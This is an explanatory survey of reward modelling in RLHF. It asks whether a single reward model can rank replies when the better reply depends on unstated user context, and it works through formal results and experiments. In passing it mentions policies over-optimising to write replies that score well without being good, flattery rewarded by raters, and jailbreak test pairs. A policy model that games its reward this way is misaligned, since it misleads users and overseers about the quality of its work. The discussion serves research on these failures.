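# Whether a single general reward model can capture context-dependent preferences over candidate replies

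## How a reward model ranks replies, and what the question is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training chat systems on people's judgements of their replies. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a function that takes a request and a reply and returns a score. They then train the language model that writes the replies, called the policy, to produce replies that score highly. Often a single reward model serves all users and all kinds of request. Researchers disagree about whether one general reward model can be enough, because the better of two replies often depends on facts missing from the request, such as who is asking and what they mean to do with the answer.

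### From comparisons to a score

The usual recipe follows InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the text-predicting model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for each of about 33,000 requests, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the policy wrote replies to about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

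Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons in the 1950s. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to request $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

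Suppose one reply scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose the first reply. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same prediction. Because only the difference between scores affects the prediction, the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average.

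Training consists of finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the reply the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater turned down, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In the example, a rater who picks the first reply adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks the second adds 1.31, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If many people vote on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each reply being chosen equals its share of the votes. A split of 65 to 35 gives a score difference of 0.62, and an even split gives a difference of zero. The loss does not depend on why the raters split, and much of the dispute stems from this.

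Two details of the last step also matter later on. The policy does not maximise the score alone. Its objective is, in the main, the expected value of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the imitation step, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy comes to write replies that score well without being good. The other detail is that each training episode consists of one request, one reply and one score. What the user says next, or does with the reply, never enters.

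The recipe worked well by the standards of its day. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. There was also some evidence that the scores generalized to people who had not supplied the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the new raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters they had trained on. That small drop is the best early evidence for a general ranker. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the aim as a reward model "independently trained" on pooled comparisons from many crowdworkers "to rate any piece of text". The five-group test does not quite show that this is possible,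 because all the raters were contractors on one project who read the same instructions and guessed what the same customers wanted.

### Who rates, and what the rater can see

The raters for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The requests came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out the models. Contractors saw the text of the request and the candidate replies. In written instructions, OpenAI asked them to make their best guess at what the customer intended, and to skip a request if the task was very unclear.

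The customer also knew why they were asking, how much they already understood, what they had tried, and eventually whether the reply was useful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a user intended may differ from what a contractor took the request to mean. Early in the project, contractors had to judge whether a reply was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph does harm in a customer-facing chatbot, but a developer building a filter for toxic text may need one.

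Practice has since become more mixed. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with material up to 2026, that professional workforces still generate the datasets for the most popular models. But some applications now show ordinary users two replies and record which one they choose, and on Arena, a public site for comparing chat models, people vote on answers to their own questions, so in both cases the rater is also the user. People who judge replies to their own requests may reward flattery, and whether the rater should be the user is an open question. Lambert credits that question to John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Many teams also replace human raters with a language model, which usually has no more than the text of the request to go on either. The leading laboratories have not disclosed how much of each kind of data they use.

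### Judgements that hold everywhere and judgements that do not

In 1970, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic if the person who makes it means it to hold in every conceivable circumstance, and non-basic otherwise. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to comparisons of replies and argue that many, perhaps most, call for a non-basic judgement. For example, the best answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

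In a fuller version of their medical case, someone pastes a line from a heart scan report and asks what it means. Reply A is four dense sentences in clinical vocabulary. Reply B explains in everyday words what the heart valve does and what the finding usually implies. A is better for a cardiologist checking a detail, and B is better for a frightened patient. This is a preference reversal, in which the request and the two replies stay the same but a change in context makes the better reply the worse one. A rater who marks B as better has made a non-basic judgement, which is true on the assumption that a patient is asking. The dataset records the judgement but not the assumption. Hidden context is context that affected a comparison in this way but is missing from the reward model's input.

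Some comparisons are close to basic. If two replies add up a column of figures and one gets the sum wrong, few circumstances would favour the wrong one. A teacher might want a plausible mistake for an exercise, though, and the toxic paragraph shows that such cases turn up in real work. How well a general ranker can work depends on how often context reverses the order among the requests people actually send, and being able to imagine a reversal for a given pair is little evidence of how often that happens.

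### What disagreement between raters shows

The evidence people most often cite for missing context is low agreement between raters, usually given as about 65%. Pitis and colleagues quote this figure, citing two sources from 2023. The first is *AlpacaEval*, an automatic evaluator for chat models that Li, Zhang and colleagues checked against human judgements. They had four crowdworkers compare the same pair of replies for each of about 650 instructions. Each worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two workers drawn at random would agree slightly less often, between 61% and 66% of the time if they judged independently.

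The second source is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), whose raters were mostly graduate students and could declare a tie. On the opening turn of a conversation, two raters agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer, and 81% of the time when only votes for a winner counted. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore between someone who saw a small difference and someone who saw none. Other figures from those years vary with the set-up. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report 62.7% agreement where "equal" was an option, while the contractors who trained InstructGPT, whom OpenAI had screened and coached, agreed 72.6% of the time. More recently, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed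 on about a quarter of the items. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because five people have more chances to differ than two, but it gives no sign that the disagreement has gone away.

Hidden context is only one of several causes of disagreement, so none of this establishes that context is missing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that raters disagreed significantly even when they understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent. Another cause is that the replies may be nearly equal in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's votes as a judge matched human votes about 70% of the time when the two chat systems were close in strength, and almost always when they were far apart. Plain inconsistency can also explain a lot. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023)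 built a simulator of human raters out of language models and flipped a quarter of its judgements at random. Policies trained on these noisy judgements, like policies trained on real human comparisons, got worse when they were optimised past a certain point. The effect was strongest when the simulator also varied the raters, but it seemed to appear even with the random flips alone, which don't depend on context.

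Agreement among raters also doesn't show that a preference is independent of context. Raters who share a background and a set of instructions may all assume that a patient is asking about the scan, and agree perfectly on a reply that would be wrong for a cardiologist. A proper test would hold the request and the replies fixed, tell the raters different things about the user, and see whether their choices change in the same way.

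### Three claims in one objection

Critics of the general ranker often run together three claims that need different evidence and call for different remedies.

A function that assigns a single number to each request and reply cannot represent a preference that reverses with context that is missing from its input. If a cardiologist prefers reply A to reply B for request x and a patient prefers B to A, the function would need both $r(x, A) > r(x, B)$ and $r(x, A) < r(x, B)$, which is impossible however much data it is trained on. Training on a mixture of the two preferences yields some kind of average. How much this matters depends on how common reversals are and on whether the context has to be left out of the input.

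Another claim is that the people who supply the comparisons do not know the facts on which the best ranking depends. If so, the problem is in the data, and a more flexible reward model would not fix it. For example, a model that can take the user's profession as input learns nothing from that input if nobody recorded the profession. The claim is strongest for contractors judging strangers' requests. It is weaker for users judging replies to their own requests, though they too may be unable to tell, when choosing, which advice will turn out well.

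The third claim is that developers cannot train a ranker apart from the system whose replies it will rank. Comparisons only cover replies that some model has already written, and, as Lambert points out, the chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the alternatives. Once training has changed the policy, it may write replies unlike any the raters saw. Lambert therefore reports a working assumption in the field that the best comparisons come from the model being trained or closely related models. Ouyang and colleagues allowed for repeating the cycle with new comparisons, although most of theirs came from models that had only been through the imitation step. A stronger version of the claim is that the policy also affects what information the ranker has, because a chat system can ask the user a question before it answers.

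Some of these claims can be true when others are false. If every rater and the reward model received the same full file on the user, the objections about expression and information would lose most of their force, but the one about separation would remain. If a laboratory instead collected new comparisons every week from its latest policy, but used contractors who knew nothing about the users, it would deal with the most common worry about separation but not with the lack of information.

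The phrase "a single general reward model" is also ambiguous. It may mean one ranking for everybody, which always puts the same two replies to a given request in the same order. Or it may mean a context-conditioned reward model, a function $r(x, z, y)$ that takes a description $z$ of the user or the situation as an extra input. This is still a single set of learned parameters serving everyone, but it can put A first for the cardiologist and B first for the patient without contradiction. The argument from expression refutes one ranking for everybody wherever reversals occur, but it does not apply to a context-conditioned model. Anyone who defends a context-conditioned model must explain where $z$ comes from and give some evidence that it affects the model's scores.

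Developers decide where to draw the line between the two. The request $x$ is whatever text they give the reward model, and it can include the earlier conversation or a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a business places before the user's words. If the hospital's system prompt describes all its users as cardiologists, the reward model has the context it needs to rank A first only if $x$ includes that prompt.

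## What a ranker learns when the context is missing

When preferences reverse from one context to another, a score that leaves out the context cannot suit everyone. Training still produces a ranking, but not necessarily the one that serves users best on average.

For a fixed request $x$, let $u(z, y)$ be how good reply $y$ is for a user in context $z$. People who send the same request may be in different contexts, with probabilities $P(z \mid x)$. The rater's choice depends on $u(z, y)$, but the reward model receives only $x$ and $y$ and returns $r(x, y)$. This set-up comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which counts as hidden context the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was told to apply, and even a momentary slip, treated as a random $z$. This broad definition makes the paper's results general, but it also groups inconsistency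 with real differences between users.

### The painkiller example

Suppose a user asks what dose of a common painkiller to take. Reply A gives the standard dose and reply B gives a cautious, lower one. The standard dose is dangerous for people with a certain illness, and the user doesn't say whether they have it. The utilities below are invented.

| | Users without the illness (80%) | Users with the illness (20%) | Average |
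|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A, standard dose | 1 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Reply B, cautious dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups need opposite orders, and $r(x, y)$ can give only one. B should come first, because its average is higher.

Now let users compare the replies themselves, knowing whether they are ill and what the dose would do to them. Suppose that choices within each group follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the utilities as scores. Users without the illness choose A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and users with it choose A with probability $\sigma(-10) \approx 0.00005$. Over the whole population, A wins

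$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.585$$

of the comparisons. The fitted model predicts this share, so its scores differ by $\log(0.585/0.415) \approx 0.34$ in favour of A. The reward model ranks the dangerous reply first.

This happens because the most an ill user can do is vote against A every time. If the standard dose were fatal and its utility were −1,000, A would still win about 58% of comparisons. The fitted score favours A until more than 32% of users have the illness, but A stops being better on average once more than 9% have it.

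Training the policy exaggerates the raters' preference. With a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy writes A about 97% of the time, even though only a narrow majority of raters preferred it.

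### Why the fitted order is a Borda count

With two replies, the fitted order simply follows the majority of comparisons. For any number of replies, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. Applied to $N$ replies, the count is the average probability of winning a comparison:

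$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

Their theorem states that $r(x, y_1) > r(x, y_2)$ exactly when $BC(y_1) > BC(y_2)$. It assumes a finite set of replies, unlimited comparisons between pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score. The proof looks at the point where the loss is lowest. There, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, each reply must satisfy

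$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $y$ against all the other replies, and the right side is its actual number of wins. A reply with more wins therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which replies it beat.

As a result, the order of A and B can depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose the dataset also contains four vague replies that give no dose and are worth −1 to everyone, and that people always pick the reply that is better for them. A wins 80% of its comparisons against every rival. B wins only 20% of the time against A but always beats the vague replies, so it wins 84% of its comparisons. B now comes first, although four users in five still prefer A to B. With the noisier choices assumed earlier, this would take seven vague replies. A is the Condorcet winner,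 the option that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and voting theory, lists the failure to choose the Condorcet winner among the known faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

In this case the extra replies produced the safer order only by accident. If the harm to ill users were −2 instead of −10, reply A would be better on average, at 0.4, as well as more popular. Nobody's choices would change, because −2 is still worse than −1, so the ranker would still put B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. The example shows why, since harms of −2 and −10 produce exactly the same comparisons but call for opposite orders.

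Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. These users mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This hurts the students who need the grant to afford college. Another of their results explains the pattern. A reply's Borda count is its percentile among the replies in each context, averaged over all contexts, so a disastrous reply counts only as last place.

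A ranker can also score an option too low. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave some options an even chance of being worth a great deal or nothing. These options had the highest average utility, but the fitted scores followed Borda counts, which put them near the middle.

Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it only adds the same kind of noise to every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when each reply's deviation from its average utility is an independent draw from one well-behaved distribution, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Careless mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but the illness doesn't meet it, because it changes the value of A by 11 points and doesn't change the value of B.

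The voting comparison also implies that raters can gain by misreporting. Someone who wants A to win can rank B below the vague replies, despite thinking B is better. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Dai and Fleisig with the point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast range of replies and changes as developers collect data. A reward model also has few comparisons for any one request and must extrapolate from similar requests. Because of these differences, the theorem is exact only for the idealised case.

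### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model returns a distribution of possible scores for each reply. In one version the distribution is a normal curve with mean $m(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the predicted probability of a choice is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m(y_1) - m(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

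where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a grid of fixed scores, so it can represent a reply that is good for most people and terrible for a few.

Comparing a reply with several others can reveal the spread in its value. Among the six painkiller replies, A beats B 80% of the time and does no better against the vague replies, even though those are worse than B for everyone. A reply with one reliable value would win more often against weaker rivals, so a wide distribution fits A better. If the data contained only A and B, many combinations of mean and spread would fit the single win percentage.

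The main test used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model had no labels showing which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. For the normal-curve version of the method, this was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data but only 0.53 on the two combined, so the method had detected the missing criterion.

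They then ranked each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. The test pairs came from jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chat system into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs. The grid version did so in 32.1% of pairs when it ranked replies by the mean and 13.4% when it ranked them by the 1st percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The experiment used 2023 models and tested how they ranked pairs of replies, without training a chat system on the scores.

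In the painkiller case, cautious ranking would put B first. This is the better single order, but because every user would get the same order, most would get a lower dose than they needed. The method also cannot tell a harm of −2 from one of −10 when both produce the same choices. It treats the values of two replies as independent draws, although the same user's illness affects both. It gives a wide spread both to replies that raters judge inconsistently and to replies that suit some users and hurt others. A wide spread is most useful as a warning that something is missing, and a developer could then inspect the data.

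### How large the error must be

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data or flexibility removes. They assume that raters belong to $K$ groups, that each group's choices follow its own Bradley-Terry model, and that each group makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the raters for every request.

For a single pair of replies the argument is short. Let $p_k$ be the probability that group $k$ prefers the first reply, $\gamma_k$ the group's share of raters, and $q$ the one probability that the reward model predicts for everybody. The extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows each rater's group, is on the left:

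$$\sum_k \gamma_k\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q) \;\ge\; 2\sum_k \gamma_k (p_k - q)^2 \;\ge\; 2\rho \sum_k (p_k - q)^2 \;\ge\; 2\rho K\, \mathrm{Var}(p_1, \dots, p_K).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the penalty for predicting $q$ when the truth is $p_k$. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at least twice the squared difference between $q$ and $p_k$. The next step replaces every share with the minimum $\rho$. The sum of squares is smallest when $q$ is the plain average of the $p_k$, where it equals $K$ times their variance. The resulting bound does not depend on $q$, so it holds for every reward function.

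Shen and colleagues state the bound slightly differently, averaging each group's probability over pairs before taking the variance. If both replies are independent draws from the same policy and nothing marks one as the first, every group's average is one half, so the variance is zero and the bound is trivial. Taking the variance pair by pair avoids this.

In the painkiller example, the best single prediction has a loss of 0.68 per comparison, compared with 0.47 for a predictor with the illness as an input. The gap is 0.21, of which the bound guarantees 0.11. But the single model's prediction of 58.5% is exactly right for a rater whose health is unknown. The error comes from the missing input, and no other predictor without it could do better on this pair, even one built from several reward models. Single scores add a further error only when there are more than two replies. A mixture of reward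 models can then reproduce a pattern in which A beats B and the vague replies equally often while B always beats the vague ones, but single scores cannot.

MiCRo is a mixture of several scoring functions, with a router that decides how much weight each one gets for a given request. Shen and colleagues tuned the router on 50 examples per criterion, with the criterion written into the request. On a dataset from Pitis and colleagues that gives a criterion for each comparison, MiCRo averaged 82% accuracy, while a single reward model that wasn't given the criterion averaged 66%. The single model scored 88% on humour but 33% on scientific rigour, well below chance, so it had in effect learned the opposite preference on rigour.

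The gap was much smaller in other experiments. On HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated replies on five qualities, the single model scored 76% and MiCRo 78%. When Shen and colleagues trained both models on a large general collection of comparisons and tested them on the data from Pitis and colleagues, the single model scored 80% and MiCRo 81%. The proof guarantees some loss whenever groups differ, but the loss can be small, and these results suggest that its size depends heavily on the training data.

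### What a minority loses when the policy is trained

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to the policy. It also divides raters into groups, and it shows that a single reward model fitted to unlimited data learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. In the painkiller example that average is 0.585. It differs from the ill users' probability of choosing A by 0.585 but from everyone else's by only 0.146, so the smaller group gets the worse fit.

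To turn this into a statement about scores, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, with weights $\phi$, and that the features never exceed a size $D$. For a group $u$ with share $\eta(u)$ they obtain

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta(u))}{4D},$$

where $\phi^*$ holds the weights fitted to everyone and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit the group. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from the rest. It is positive only if one group is the clear outlier, which the proof assumes. A further step, which needs every reply to keep some minimum probability under the policy, shows that a policy trained on $\phi^*$ must do worse for this group than a policy trained for the group alone. The published formula for that shortfall puts the bound on $\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\|$ into a squared expression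 without squaring its numerator, so its exact size is unreliable. The direction is sound under the assumptions: the loss grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result shows only that one policy that does not know the user's group cannot be the best policy for each group when the groups want different things. Their own remedy has the same limit. They sort raters into groups by their choices, learn a reward model for each group, and train one policy to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. In the painkiller case, this policy gives everyone B, so users without the illness still lose out.

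Their experiments show how strongly group size matters. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users, one that wanted answers a schoolchild could follow and one that wanted answers only a doctoral student could follow. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices 67% and 70% of the time, which suggests that the groups agreed on many pairs. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority. They also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the ten-to-one data. Its replies beat the starting model's 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With the max-min method, the figures were 58% and 60%.

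Later results for this kind of mixture are less consistent. Shen and colleagues tested a fixed-weight version modelled on the one in *MaxMin-RLHF*. This version beat a single reward model by 78% to 66% on the data from Pitis and colleagues, but both scored 76% on HelpSteer2.

### What changes if the model is given the context

All three results concern a reward model that does not receive $z$, and their assumptions fail once it does. If the user states in the request that they have the illness, the share of raters without the illness is zero for that request, so $\rho$ is zero and the bound from MiCRo disappears. When the *MaxMin-RLHF* inequality is applied only to requests of this kind, $\eta(u)$ is 1 and the right side is also zero. The Borda theorem still holds, but the average is now over users who all need the same order.

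So none of these proofs shows that a context-conditioned reward model must fail. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models use a stated context well. Even an ordinary request may reveal some of the missing context. For example, someone who mentions a recent hospital stay is more likely to be ill. Only what remains uncertain given the text is hidden from the model.

### When an average is the right answer

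Sometimes a system cannot find out the context. A leaflet writer has to recommend one dose to every reader, and is not at fault for being unable to examine them. A defender of the general ranker can say the same of a chat system that must reply at once to an anonymous request. If nothing more can be known, any system has to settle on one ranking of the replies, and the sensible aim is a ranking that works well on average.

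The painkiller example supports a good part of this defence. Giving everyone A, the reply with the higher fitted score, yields −1.2 per user. Giving everyone B yields 0, and giving each user the right reply would yield 0.8. So 1.2 of the total loss of 2.0 comes from a bad way of averaging, and only 0.8 from not knowing who is ill. A general ranker could in principle avoid the loss of 1.2.

It is hard to decide which average to use. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard expected utility as a natural choice, and they show that a model would learn it if raters gave each reply a utility score and the model fitted those scores by least squares. But raters would have to use the same scale, and anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. They also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and the Borda count at least limits how much any one person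 can sway the result. The max-min rule gives too much weight to rare cases. It would withhold the standard dose from everyone even if only one user in 10,000 had the illness, whereas expected utility would switch to B only if more than 9% of users had it.

For medical doses, where one side risks serious harm and the other a mild inconvenience, expected utility seems clearly better than counting votes. The advantage is less obvious in a dispute about tone or politics, where nobody can say whose dislike is ten times stronger. The defence also assumes that nothing more can be known, but a chat system, unlike a leaflet, can ask. In the painkiller example, finding out whether the user is ill raises utility by 0.8 per user on average, so a question is worthwhile if answering it lowers the user's utility by less than that.

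## Telling the ranker the context

The most direct response to the impossibility results is a context-conditioned reward model, which takes the context as part of its input. Pitis and colleagues derived a bound on the error of such a model, then tested how well language models judge replies when given the context.

### Splitting the error

As before, a request $x$ comes from context $z$ with probability $p(z \mid x)$. Let $\Delta_z$ be the amount by which reply A is better than reply B in context $z$. The quantity to estimate is A's average advantage,

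$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \Delta_z.$$

This is the average-utility standard from the painkiller example. Ordinary training follows the Borda count, so it doesn't reach this standard. The ranker has an estimate $\hat\Delta_z$ for each context and an estimate $\hat p(z \mid x)$ of how likely each context is, so its overall estimate is $\hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p(z \mid x)\, \hat\Delta_z$. The analysis treats an ordinary reward model as if it computed both parts implicitly, although it computes neither separately.

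Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \hat\Delta_z$ splits the error into two sums:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z \big(p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big|}_{\text{error in judging given the context}} + \underbrace{\sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|}_{\text{error in inferring the context}}.$$

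In the painkiller example, the standard dose has an advantage of 1 for most users and −10 for the fifth who are ill, or −1.2 on average. A ranker that puts the advantage for ill users at −9 and their share at 10% gets an overall estimate of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$, so it can't choose between the replies. Its judging error is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ and its inference error is $1 \times 0.1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. Here they add up to the estimate's total error of 1.2, but in other cases they partly cancel and the true error is smaller than the bound. Correcting only the ranker's estimate of the harm to ill users would leave an error of 1.1, while correcting only its estimate of their share would leave 0.2.

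If there is one true context $c$ and the ranker settles on a guess $\hat c$, the bound becomes

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

A wrong guess about the context does no harm if the ranker would compare the replies the same way in the guessed context and the real one. Mistaking a cardiologist for a heart surgeon probably doesn't matter when the choice is between clinical and everyday wording.

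The balance between the two errors depends on how much the context contains. An ordinary reward model gets no context, so there is nothing to infer and all the error comes from judging. At the opposite extreme, the context might read "the preferred reply is B". Judging is then trivial, but inferring that context from the request is as hard as working out the best reply. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They also suggest that a request has fewer plausible contexts than possible replies. If so, annotators' time could be better spent recording contexts than ranking more replies.

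Stating the true context removes the inference error, and experimenters can then measure the judging error on its own.

### Preferences built to reverse

Measuring the judging error requires comparisons in which the better reply depends on the context, and existing data contained few of them. For example, in Preference Bench, an earlier dataset with a criterion for each comparison, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the right reply 89% of the time without seeing the criterion.

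Pitis and colleagues therefore built their own dataset. They started with about 42,000 requests from a public collection, excluding those with a definite correct answer. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote two criteria and two replies, with each reply better on a different criterion. It also wrote a scenario for each criterion, describing who was asking and why, and was told not to state the criterion outright. Between these steps, GPT-4 Turbo checked the results and was told to reject anything doubtful. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

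One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Reply A covers vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Reply B covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. A is better if the criterion is verified facts about nutrition and history, and B is better if it is the economic impact on the food industry. In the matching scenarios, a high-school student is writing for a nutrition class or a business competition. Neither reply is a five-paragraph essay, but both fall short in the same way, so which one is better still depends on the context.

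The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model chose the reply that suited the context. The first two rows show the same 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after Pitis and colleagues trained it on the new data.

| | No context | Stated criterion | Stated scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (7B), before training | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Reward model (7B), after training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
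| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 comparisons per column) | – | 97% | 95% |

Scores without context are close to 50% because each reply is better in one of the two contexts. Scenarios were harder than criteria for every model because the model had to work out what such a user would want. GPT-4 Turbo's scores probably understate its ability, because it rated each reply separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random.

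The jump from 74.9% to 96.2% is good evidence for a single context-conditioned model. Training took one pass through about 34,000 comparisons, of which some 13,000 were ordinary ones with a vague context such as "Overall quality". The same training improved a reward model with only 2 billion parameters from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios. The gain was smaller on Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset that uses system prompts as contexts. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 67.9% to 78.7% there, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

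Context also made less difference on ordinary comparisons. On votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the trained model agreed with users 77.2% of the time without context. Agreement was 78.1% when GPT-4 wrote a likely criterion after reading the request and both replies, and 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which reply the user had chosen. In that last case, the context comes close to naming the winner, so the result is weak evidence of what a ranker could do before the user has chosen.

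### Contexts that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues also tried contexts that conflict with the usual idea of a good reply. In one, they told the ranker that the aim was to collect bad examples and that it should rate poor replies higher, as a developer building a filter might ask. A ranker that followed this context perfectly would reverse all its usual choices, so if it normally agreed with Chatbot Arena users 77% of the time, it would now agree 23% of the time.

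UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, fell only from 77.1% to 71.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct from 72.7% to 69.8%. Larger models responded much more. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 72.0% to 39.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct from 77.8% to 35.2%. The model trained on the reversal data fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, so the context had cancelled its usual preference without reversing it.

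The other context described a game of nonsense in which ratings should be random, so agreement with users should have been about 50%. It was 49.8% for GPT-4 Turbo but still 71.8% for UltraRM.

These failures point to a weakness in the reversal data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both replies in each pair to be good, so general quality and context seldom favor different replies. A model can score 98.5% by using context to choose between two good replies, without learning to let context override its general idea of quality.

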